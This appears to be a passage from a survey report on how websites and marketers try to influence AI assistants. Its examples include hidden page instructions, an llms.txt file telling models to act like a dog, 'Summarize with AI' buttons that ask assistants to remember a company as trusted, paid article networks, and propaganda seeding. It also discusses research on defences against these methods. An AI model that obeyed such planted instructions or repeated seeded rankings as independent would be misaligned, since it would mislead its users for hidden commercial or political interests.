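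Many sites probably rejected the researchers' ChatGPT requests as fake, because the requests didn't come from an AI company's own network addresses. The result therefore doesn't show that a fifth of popular sites shut out ChatGPT. The figure for Googlebot supports this explanation, since few sites want to disappear from Google. The researchers also had Anthropic's real software try to fetch 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. It received 77% of them and skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. Sites blocked it on only 2%. The researchers did not repeat this check with other companies' software.

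News sites are among the stricter sites, refusing training crawlers 28% of the time, compared with 15% for software and documentation sites. Reuters and Time now block bots by default and admit only those on a list, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Reuters lists only bots that bring it something in return, such as a licence fee or visitors. It says it has not lost traffic so far, but it had studied its visitors for two years to find bots it could block without losing revenue. Other publishers may not be able to choose so carefully.

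Blocking AI crawlers may also affect the quality of the pages they can still read. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites restricted AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites did, according to a summary by Mehri and colleagues.

A site can ask AI crawlers for payment instead of refusing them outright. Cloudflare launched a system for this, called pay per crawl, in July 2025. Requests for payment made up 3.9% of the refusals that Chen, Chen and Karray recorded for AI names.

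A fee per visit may bring in less than publishers expect, because assistants reuse saved copies of pages. Chen, Canini and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a copy fetched for another. OpenAI kept its copies for about half an hour, and the other two kept theirs for a day or more. If a hundred people ask about the same kettle review while a copy is stored, the publisher may receive only one fee and record only one visit.

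### Traps and test phrases

Other sites try to waste an unwanted bot's time. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, launched in March 2025, leads misbehaving bots into decoy pages. The time wasted varies by bot. When Chen, Canini and colleagues set up an endless chain of redirects, OpenAI's software followed one redirect and Anthropic's followed nine, while xAI's sent between 57 and 77 requests. Each request also used the site's own capacity. All three services fetch pages to answer users' questions, so a trap can leave a potential customer without an answer.

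Some website owners want to find out whether an AI system is reading their pages, as do employers who plant odd phrases in job advertisements. Common Crawl found an llms.txt file, titled as an AI training policy, with instructions for models to behave like a dog and open a second page on the site. A visit to that page would suggest that a model had followed the instructions.

The owner can infer much less from the absence of a response, because in tests by Khodayari and colleagues, commercial models hardly ever obeyed instructions in web pages. A filter may also treat the page as an attack.

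### Self-serving rankings

A kettle manufacturer could publish a list of the ten best kettles, put its own first and hope that AI assistants repeat the ranking as if it were independent. *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole*, by the marketing agency SEO Sherpa, describes a profitable business in such lists and in manufactured mentions of brands on other sites. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google warned against self-serving lists in spring 2026.

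Such a list can be honest. The manufacturer may believe its kettle is the best, and a reader who sees the company's name at the top of the page can allow for its interest. The list becomes deceptive if the company hides that interest, for example by publishing on a site that looks like an independent reviewer's.

### Showing AI systems a different page

When a site uses cloaking, readers can't judge what the AI system saw because they never see it themselves. The practice seems to be rare. Among the popular sites that Chen, Chen and Karray examined, only four served AI systems text addressed to them that browsers didn't receive. Three of these cases were harmless, such as documentation written for coding agents. The real number could be higher, because a site could serve its special version only to visitors from an AI company's own IP addresses.

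The fourth site, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored text to the pages it gave AI crawlers, but not to those it gave people and Googlebot. The researchers say this matches earlier reports about the same publisher, which their references identify as Time. Time had told Digiday that it was selling ads aimed at AI agents, written as questions and answers about a brand and labelled as sponsored. Mobian creates the ads and places them in Markdown copies of Time's articles.

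Time presents its advertisements for AI agents as a new way for brands to reach language models. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* quotes Vincent Schmalbach, who objects that people who read the site have no idea what Time tells the models. Perplexity also objected to the ads. It stopped them from influencing its index and warned that publishers who use them risk a lower reputation there, according to *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* (Guaglione, 2026).

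The label counts in Time's favour, but while the model receives it, the person who reads the answer may not see it. Google's rule on cloaking may not apply, because Google's crawler received the same page as people did.

### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies add a second request for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

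If the kettle blogger installed such a button, a reader who clicked it would get a summary of the review, and the assistant might also save a note that the blog is an authority on kitchen appliances. Weeks later, the reader might ask about toasters, and the note could affect the answer even if the assistant never opened the blog again.

Assistants learn to distrust instructions in web pages, such as the hidden line, but text from the button arrives where the user's own words would be. A model that follows its user's instructions therefore has less reason to refuse it.

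Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security company. Microsoft traced the practice to free software that adds the buttons to a website. The software's makers advertise it as a "growth hack" for language models.

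Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. It cautions that the effect varies between assistants and has changed over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Because the researchers looked only at links in email, they would also have missed buttons whose links nobody had emailed.

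Users can protect themselves by checking where a button leads before they click, and by looking through their assistant's saved memories and deleting any they don't recognise.

### What Google treats as spam

Until May 2026, Google defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into "ranking content highly". The 15 May wording refers instead to "featuring content prominently" and gives attempts to manipulate AI responses as an example (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*).

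Besides hidden text and cloaking, the policies forbid "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Google's guide applies this rule directly to GEO. A shop would break the rule if it published nearly identical pages on the best kettle for students, for small kitchens and for every other search a model might generate, mainly to influence rankings or AI responses.

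Google finds violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, since April 2026 it may also base manual actions on reports from the public, which could include complaints from competitors.

In its policy, Google promises to notify owners through Search Console, its service for site owners, and to let them appeal when reviewers penalise a site for hosting outside content mainly to exploit the site's ranking. The policy includes no promise of notice when an automated system lowers a page. A site that fixes the problem may still wait months for the automated systems to recognise that it complies. Meanwhile, its owner would have trouble telling a penalty from ordinary turnover, since AI Overviews replace most of the pages they cite within about two months.

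The policy also applies only to Google Search, not to ChatGPT or Claude. A "Summarize with AI" button that opens another company's assistant doesn't involve Google's results.

### Where legitimate optimisation ends

Google asks owners to consider whether visitors would find a page satisfying. Microsoft accepts GEO by name, but its Bing guidelines now treat language engineered to trigger citations as a form of keyword stuffing, which means filling a page with search terms. Marketers disagree about how much these rules prohibit. SEO Sherpa presents Google's May update as closing a loophole that consultants had sold for two years. Schwartz says only that some popular advice on AI search may break the rules. Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that white text on a white background is a trick from the early days of search optimisation.

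The platforms' rules depend heavily on intent, which is hard to judge from outside. Everyone who practises GEO wants to influence AI responses, and Google doesn't say how much influence counts as manipulation. An easier test is often whether a method would still work if the user could see it. Moving the boiling times to the top of a kettle review passes, because it helps people as well as models. The hidden line fails, and so does a button that saves a recommendation without telling the person who clicks it.

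The manufacturer's list of best kettles is harder to classify. Anyone who opens the page can see that the manufacturer wrote it, but an assistant may repeat the ranking without saying so.

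## Does content written to influence assistants change their answers?

Rewriting a page can change how an assistant uses it once the page is in the model's context. There is much less evidence that rewriting helps a page get into the context, or that paying for promotional articles gets a company recommended more often.

### The first experiments

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimisation" in *GEO* and tested nine forms of it. For each of 1,000 questions, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the text of Google's top five results and asked for an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one randomly chosen page of the five and compared the answers. Some rewrites added quotations, statistics or references. Others made the text more fluent or filled it with search terms.

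Their main measure was the share of the answer that cites a page, with early sentences counting for more:

visibility = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−*p*/*n*)) / total words in the answer

The sum covers the sentences that cite the page, *p* is a sentence's position, and *n* is the number of sentences. In an answer with ten sentences of equal length, the first counts about 2.5 times as much as the last. The researchers then scaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100%.

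An unmodified page had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this the most, to 27.2%, a gain of about 8 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2% and references to 24.6%, while adding search terms lowered it to 17.7%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that people often repeat the "up to 40%" figure from this experiment as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The experiment couldn't support that promise, because the model had already been given the five pages.

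Aggarwal and colleagues also tried Perplexity, where quotations raised the average share from 24.1% to 29.1%. Martinez notes that this test had only 200 examples and that the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

Some of the rewrites were also dishonest. One published example adds "a staggering 70%" rise in robot use to an article about work. Martinez points out that the method did not strictly require new statistics and references to be true.

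### Why later tests found smaller gains

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same rewrites, and two new ones, on about 1,900 queries. Three of the six subject areas involved recommending products, and the other three involved answering questions from web pages, news or debates. The researchers measured how many places a page moved up in the order of citations.

Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method, putting a summary for language models at the top of a product description, moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 of a place. The product rose in 26% of cases, fell in 13% and didn't move in 61%. Adding statistics, one of the better methods in the 2023 experiment, pushed pages down by 0.8 of a place in debates.

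The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more. When the researchers put a retail product first in the context, it rose by an average of 2.77 places in the answer. A site owner can't choose that position, but a page that ranks higher in the underlying search may get it, so ordinary search optimisation is still useful.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the choice of measure. An assistant can write more about a page without citing it any earlier, so both findings could be right. But Puerto and colleagues also state that the 2023 scores generally fall once position is taken into account, which is inconsistent with the published figures, because the rise from 19.3% to 27.2% already includes position. The same method scores 27.8% on word count alone, and that small gap may be the decrease they meant. The models and tasks also differed,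 so the choice of measure probably isn't the whole explanation.

Neither experiment tested whether a search system would find the rewritten page. A page's chance of a citation is

P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(cited, if retrieved)

Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of retrieving a kettle review and a 20% chance of citing it once retrieved, so the overall chance of a citation is 10%. If a rewrite raises the chance of citation after retrieval to 25% but makes the page match searches less well, which lowers the chance of retrieval to 35%, the overall chance falls to 8.75%.

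SAGEO Arena, a test by Kim and colleagues, included the search step. According to Martinez, it used 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Rewriting only a page's main text made the page about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results, 16% less likely to stay in the top ten after a second round of ranking, and 6% less likely to be cited.

The evidence on visitors is even weaker. Martinez describes a website where visits from ChatGPT to optimised pages grew 5.7-fold. Visits from ChatGPT to its other pages grew 3.5-fold over the same period because more people were using ChatGPT. A statistical model estimated that the changes produced a further 1.8-fold increase, but a check using a false start date suggested that chance could explain it. None of the 45 studies established a lasting effect, across several assistants, on whether assistants find a page or on what users do next.

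### When competitors optimise too

The five shares in the 2023 experiment add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When they added references to every page, the share of the page that Google ranked fifth rose 115% on average, and the top page's share fell 30%.

They see this as good news for small businesses, which struggle to reach the top of ordinary search results, but that may be too optimistic. A page in fifth place already ranks above almost every other page on the web, and the finding doesn't help a small business whose page the search doesn't return. The 115% increase is also relative to the fifth page's earlier share, so it doesn't mean that the page overtook the first.

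Puerto and colleagues varied the number of competitors that used a method, from one in ten to all ten. Early adopters gained the most, and the average gain shrank towards zero as more competitors joined in. Each seller still has a reason to keep paying for the same kind of rewrite, since one that stops while its rivals continue may fall behind.

### Tests with recent assistants

The early experiments used older models. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including ChatGPT with GPT-6, on real web pages. They invented 80 brands in unusual product categories and published six versions of each product. One version had a plain description, and the other five each had a description and seven customer reviews rewritten using a different GEO method. All six had the same specifications, and their prices were within 0.2% of the brand's base price.

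The researchers gave each assistant the six addresses and asked it to rank the products. Claude received the text directly instead of opening the pages. An assistant with no preference would rank each version first about 17% of the time. The table shows how often each version came first.

| Version | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
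| CORE | 76.3% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 2.6% |
| Statistics Addition | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| E-GEO | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 41.0% |
| AgenticGEO | 3.8% | 8.8% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| C-SEO | 2.5% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 7.7% |

CORE, which repeatedly revises text using feedback from rankings, won easily on the three assistants but came last with Claude. Claude received only the text rather than live pages, but so did DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-4o, which still favoured CORE, so that doesn't explain the result. A rewrite that works on one company's model can evidently backfire on another's.

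Several features of the test helped CORE. Unlike the other methods, CORE had an extra round of tuning based on ChatGPT's rankings. Three of the six researchers had also helped develop CORE. An honest shop can't rewrite its customers' reviews, so the figures overstate what a legitimate seller could achieve.

Gemini's results were also unstable. At equal prices, CORE won 82.5% of the time when the researchers shuffled the addresses, but only 28.8% when it was always first in the list and 23.8% when it was always last. Position alone can't explain the low rates in both fixed orders.

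Some of the persuasion relied on invented evidence. A program that compared the descriptions with the specifications flagged all 80 rewrites with added statistics, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". It flagged only six of the other 320 rewrites, so most of the methods didn't depend on made-up numbers.

A passing mention of a brand in a source can be enough for an assistant to name it in an answer. Kriplani (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, added the name of an invented brand to one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles, without recommending it or including any instructions. In the most favourable combination of model and questions, 62.7% of answers named the brand, though none of the questions had mentioned it. The effect of one altered page on the open web would probably be much smaller, because the articles in the study were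 already in the collection that the system searched, and some of the questions were based on them.

### A network of paid articles

These researchers all wrote the content themselves. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for content that companies had paid for and checked whether assistants used it.

The researchers began by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor. The accounts that published the articles had also promoted other clients, so the researchers searched for those clients' names, found more accounts, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, used the same titles as other accounts for the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

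The search covered three platforms where users can publish articles: Bilibili (best known for video), Baidu's Baijiahao, and 360kuai, from the search company Qihoo 360. It found 3,755 accounts. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them and classified 466,357 articles from those accounts as paid placements.

Both totals are inferred, because the two articles the researchers ordered are the only ones known to be paid for. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. Software classified the rest by their wording, format or the account's history, and a human checker agreed with its labels on 89% of a sample of 153 articles. The search found only accounts that used the clients' names in titles, so the network may be larger.

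The rule for identifying accounts in the network is harder to assess. In a sample of 72 accounts, 92% of those the rule accepted belonged to the network. But 65 of the 72 were in the network, so accepting every account would have been right 90% of the time.

The evidence of coordination is strong. When two accounts on different platforms repeatedly posted articles with the same titles, the second copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the first. One title pattern for anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times across 215 accounts. The typical Bilibili account in the network had nine followers, so the articles were clearly not meant to build a readership there.

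Most clients sell ordinary goods and services. Among the lesser-known brands, consumer goods make up 36% of the placements, health products 17% and financial services 14%. The usual format is a ranked list or buying guide that puts the client first without disclosing the client's involvement. In the main group of Bilibili accounts, such articles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

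### How often assistants cited the network

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants ten questions, usually three times each. Nine of the questions were requests for recommendations in a category that the network targets, such as road bikes or liver pills. For these, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve.

It is often impossible to know who is behind a page, so the researchers used three levels of attribution. Each level includes the pages counted at the previous level.

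| Level | Pages counted | All nine assistants | Wenxin | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A network account published the page | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Extended | Also copies with a matching title, and pages with a network account in the byline | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Broad | Also any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The strict level misses articles that other websites copied. The broad level counts genuine news and independent reviews, so it is too high. The true figure for these questions probably lies between 4.5% and 20%, though the strict level also includes a few real news outlets, and removing them lowers it to 3.9%.

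Tang and colleagues conclude that every assistant they tested cites the network's articles. Their evidence doesn't establish this for ChatGPT, because all of its matches are at the broad level and could be genuine coverage. The researchers also tested ChatGPT and Gemini through APIs, using older models that included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Baidu's Wenxin had the highest share at every level, mostly because it draws heavily on Baijiahao. Most of the other assistants cited the network mainly through copies on news portals and similar sites. These percentages don't apply to AI answers in general, because the researchers chose questions that the network's articles were written to answer.

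### Did the articles work?

For a second test, the researchers chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked one shopping question for each. Across 334 answers from eight assistants, 52% named the client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category. With only 14 questions, the gap could be due to chance.

A comparison with category leaders can't show what the articles added, although according to the abstract the work "demonstrates the effectiveness" of such placements. Measuring the effect would require knowing how often assistants named the same brands before their campaigns, or how often they name similar brands that bought no articles. Some clients also have genuine coverage, and companies that can afford a long campaign may already be better known.

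Clients with more articles did not appear in more answers. Among the 14 clients, the correlation between the number of articles placed and how often assistants named the client was slightly negative (−0.26) and not significant. Among 40 other clients, it was almost exactly zero. This doesn't rule out an effect, since a few articles could be enough, or the brands that assistants overlook may buy the most articles. Still, it gives clients little reason to pay for a hundred more.

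Citations seem more closely tied to whether an answer names the client. In the first test, 59% of answers named the client when at least one cited page did, compared with 15% when none did. The cited pages may have caused the mentions, but a popular brand would also appear in more pages and more answers. The paper later says that its results show "exposure and claim overlap, not causal effects", which is a fairer summary than the abstract.

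The most persuasive case involves a bicycle brand. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming it, and many described the market as "one king and four queens", with this brand as king. Wenxin repeated the phrase in two of three answers when asked to rank road bikes. Such a distinctive phrase is easier to trace than a brand's name, though the researchers couldn't identify the page Wenxin took it from. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed this brand's title to commercial promotion.

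Assistants didn't always adopt the network's version. The network had published articles defending a stock-advice company, but 19 of 25 answers about whether the company was reliable mentioned that a regulator had penalised it.

### Two demonstrations and the advantage of an empty field

If an assistant recommends an invented product, the pages planted to promote it must be responsible, because nobody has reviewed the product and no model has learned about it in training. According to Tang and colleagues, China's national consumer-rights broadcast on 15 March 2026 showed a paid service that got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. In a similar test, assistants repeated a BBC reporter's invented ranking of technology journalists by their talent for eating hot dogs.

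These demonstrations prove that planted content can change an answer, which the network study couldn't prove. But they don't show how often this happens, because their makers could choose a subject with little or no competition.

Competition affects whether a planted page appears in an assistant's search results, because a search returns the pages that best match the question. Someone who asks for the best kettle under $60 will get dozens of reviews, and a planted page has to outrank many of them. If only one page discusses the best kettle for a narrowboat, it will probably be among the results even if the site is obscure.

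Second, the model has no other source to compare the page with. Other kettle reviews might place Brand K near the bottom, but nobody else had ranked journalists by their hot-dog eating. The model can either repeat the page's claim or respond that there isn't enough evidence. Models often give an answer anyway, as most did in Schuster and colleagues' experiment with invented facts.

The network study doesn't clearly support this explanation, though it is plausible. Answers named the clients 79% to 100% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Clients did no better in categories without a dominant brand, although the strength of the leading brand is only a rough guide to how much competing content exists.

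The same point limits some of the experiments. Kong and colleagues deliberately chose unusual products and told the assistants to use only the six pages, so their results may be a better guide to obscure questions than to questions about common products such as kettles.

### What the network did after the broadcast

After the broadcast used ranked lists as its example, the network's rankings became less common. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, titles with a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles with a buyer's question, such as which brand to choose, rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month didn't fall.

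The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until September 2026, then dropped them within days. Of its next 80 articles, 71 took another form. Many were supposed corrections that called rankings or AI answers misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing. The change came around the time China's internet regulator issued a bulletin against GEO marketing. The timing suggests a reaction, but Tang and colleagues point out that the clients may have started asking for something different.

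### Filtering promotional pages

Promotional articles are harder to filter than injected instructions because they may contain no commands, hidden text or false statements. The rewrites in *GEO* add statistics, quotations and references, which good pages also have.

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) describes three simple defences for a search service. The service can label suspicious pages, move them down the list and warn the model about them. It can remove every page above a certain suspicion score. Or it can filter the text for 24 typical marketing phrases, such as "expert-curated". Writers can evade a phrase filter by rewording, as they can with injections.

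A more elaborate defence comes from Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*. It has two stages:

1. A small model ranks ten candidate pages and passes on the top five. The researchers trained it to rank an original page, and another relevant page, above a version rewritten with GEO. A further term in the training discourages it from changing how the unmodified pages rank against each other.
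2. The model that writes the answer receives a set of rules for judging sources. It can keep a page as normal evidence, treat it as suspicious and use it only as a fallback, or filter it out. Another model wrote the rules by comparing cases in which the defence worked with cases in which it failed.

The researchers built the defence from only 36 cases and tested it on 616 others, each with one rewritten page among ten candidates. Without a defence, five models used the rewritten page as a source in an average of 50.3% of their answers. A filter for unusual text made almost no difference (50.0%), and a general warning in the prompt helped only a little (47.0%). The two-stage defence lowered the figure to 6.2%. It also worked on four rewriting methods that were absent from the 36 cases.

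A defence could reduce the use of rewritten pages by making the model distrust every page, so the researchers also compared the use of unmodified pages with its level when no rewritten page was present. On average, the defended models kept 94% of that use. With GPT-5.5, the first stage alone reduced the use of rewritten pages from 45% to 10% and kept 99% of the use of unmodified pages. Adding the rules reduced the use of rewritten pages to 5%, but kept only 87% of the use of unmodified pages.

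Some of the rewritten pages probably deserved to be cited, since they had the same facts as the originals, which were candidates for the same question. Li and colleagues define an attack by the author's malicious purpose, but the training examples differ only in presentation. The defence could so learn to demote a kettle blogger who followed Microsoft's advice and tidied up an honest review. A fair test would also measure how often the defence rejects pages that honest publishers have optimised themselves.

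*GEO-Flag* (2026) treats detecting deliberately optimised pages as a separate task. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) focuses on rewrites that distort information, and requires a good defence to reduce misinformation without suppressing optimised pages from legitimate publishers. That is a more useful goal than removing all optimisation, because some of it, such as adding clear headings, doesn't harm readers.

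Martinez proposes four tests for telling the two apart: whether the facts remain true, whether the evidence is genuine, whether the page contains hidden commands, and whether it discloses its commercial purpose. Software can scan for hidden commands, but a filter that checks only the text usually can't detect whether somebody paid for it. Martinez also warns that a strict filter against promotion may hurt small businesses that describe their own products honestly.

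### Judging accounts as well as articles

Tang and colleagues recommend looking at who publishes an article and what else they publish. On its own, an article placed by a campaign can pass for an ordinary buying guide, but it looks very different next to 200 others with nearly the same title, from accounts that promote the same unrelated clients in the same weeks. These patterns also continued after the titles changed. When the bicycle campaign stopped publishing rankings, 16 of the 27 accounts that posted its new articles had posted rankings for the brand the month before.

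The most useful step for an assistant may be to count a coordinated group of pages as one source. Schuster and colleagues found that models give too much weight to repetition, so a model can treat 50 copies of a claim as 50 independent sources. Combining pages with nearly identical titles before the model reads them would remove much of the advantage of repetition. It would also catch copies on other websites, where most of the assistants encountered the network.

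Judging an account by its history requires data that most assistants don't have. Baidu is in a good position to do it, because it runs both Wenxin and Baijiahao, where Wenxin found 41% of its citations in the second test. An outside company such as OpenAI may see only the article on a news portal, with no sign of the account that first published it.

Account signals can also mislead. Several shops might use the manufacturer's headline to announce the same kettle on the day it goes on sale. When Tang and colleagues' rule was checked, it wrongly flagged five of the seven ordinary accounts. Seven is too few to estimate an error rate, so a platform would need a much larger test before using such a rule to hide articles.

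## How does this selection change what users learn?

Measuring how assistants change what people learn requires comparing what users believe after reading an AI answer with what they would have believed after an ordinary search. Most published studies instead check the answers or ask people about their habits, so they are better evidence of what could mislead users than of how many people it misleads.

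This selection could affect many users. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57% of respondents in a 2026 survey of nine countries had seen or used an AI answer in a search engine in the past week. In response to another question, 38% said they had used generative AI to get information, up from 24% a year earlier. In the six countries with earlier data, only 9% had used it for news.

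### Errors in answers about news

One of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting.

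They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). An answer could fail on sourcing by linking to a page that didn't support its claim, giving no source, or naming one that nobody could verify. Some of those answers were still accurate, so the 45% figure doesn't measure how often assistants get the news wrong.

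| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the totals considerably. The other three average about 34% for any significant problem and 18% for sourcing.

Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. This is a reasonable way to test how assistants represent a particular broadcaster, but few users would make such a request, and it may have caused sourcing errors that a plain question would not. The journalists rated only AI answers, so the figures can't be used to tell whether a reader would have done better with a page of search results. The broadcasters also compete with assistants for audiences, and in their report they ask regulators to consider how prominently assistants display public broadcasters'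 content.

Some of the errors came from choosing the wrong page on a reputable site. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical segment from the broadcaster and presented its jokes as fact. Gemini's link led to a *Telegraph* video with none of this information. A filter that approved or rejected whole sites would have let the satire through.

Problems other than sourcing were most common in answers about complicated or fast-moving stories. Journalists found them in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

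The BBC had run an earlier version of the test on its own. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the BBC's part of the later one. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures describe products from mid-2025, and the companies have released several newer models since.

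### Propaganda and gaps in coverage

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an estimate quoted in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Few people read the sites, and some researchers believe their main purpose is to get Russian claims into the training data and search results of AI systems, a practice they call "LLM grooming".

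In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, arguing that chatbots mostly cite such sites when they encounter a "data void", a subject that reliable sources hardly cover. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation along with answers that repeated it.

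In one test, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered widely debunked claims, and five matched very specific stories from the Pravda network. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations appeared in Copilot's answers to the very specific prompts, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia.

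Most answers that cited the Pravda network did not endorse its claims. But about a third of those presented its sites as one side in conflicting reports, which gives a propaganda site more credit than it deserves.

Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would produce such citations for all kinds of prompts, not only narrow ones. That may be true of claims a model learned in training. It is less convincing for live search, where influencing results is easiest on a question nobody else has answered, as the invented hot-dog ranking showed. Grooming and data voids could therefore both produce the pattern the researchers found. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately, and Lawfare describes both accidental repetition and deliberate targeting. The test is better evidence that people who ask broad questions about the war will seldom encounter the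 network than it is evidence against grooming.

The distinction affects which remedy would work. The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their training data, which should help against grooming in training. It wouldn't stop an assistant built on the model from finding the same sites in a live search. Reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help with search, regardless of who caused the gap in coverage.

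Live search may have made the problem worse at first. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims on news subjects 35% of the time in 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, Mezha reported. NewsGuard attributes the increase to chatbots answering from search results instead of declining questions, as they had before. Refusals also fell in the broadcasters' test, from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5%.

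How often assistants cite propaganda also depends on the question. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in five languages. Of these answers, 18% cited Russian state media or other sites linked to the Russian state, but only two links were to the Pravda network. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded material supporting a pro-Russian view. Vykopal and colleagues found hardly any such effect when users only seemed to believe a false claim, so a direct request for one-sided evidence may matter more than the user's apparent opinion. A citation is weaker evidence of harm than a repeated falsehood, since an answer may cite Russian state media to report what Russia claims.

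The most recent test is more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American radio network NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. In July 2026, they asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

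NPR also compared AI answers with ordinary search. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, while a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though a search engine needed only one sound link to pass and a user might have opened a different link.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories for which they appeared. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context. Microsoft's summaries no longer appear for the failed questions that NPR sent it, but this doesn't show how Bing would handle new false stories.

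### Whose pages are missing

An assistant can cite only what it can reach, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. The available evidence doesn't suggest that assistants replace blocked newspapers with misinformation sites. In the test by Vykopal and colleagues, assistants rarely cited non-credible sites, even though many publishers already blocked crawlers. An assistant that can't read one newspaper may find the same facts in another, or in a government document.

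The loss is likely to be greater where few other sources exist. A local newspaper may be the only outlet that covered a council meeting, and a small country may have only a handful of newsrooms. Counts of blocked crawlers don't show what assistants cite in these cases, so the effect of blocking on answer quality is still mostly inferred.

Language affects the selection too. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. They attribute it to state control over what is published in each country's language. This can happen without anyone targeting an AI system, because censorship has already removed much of the competing material.

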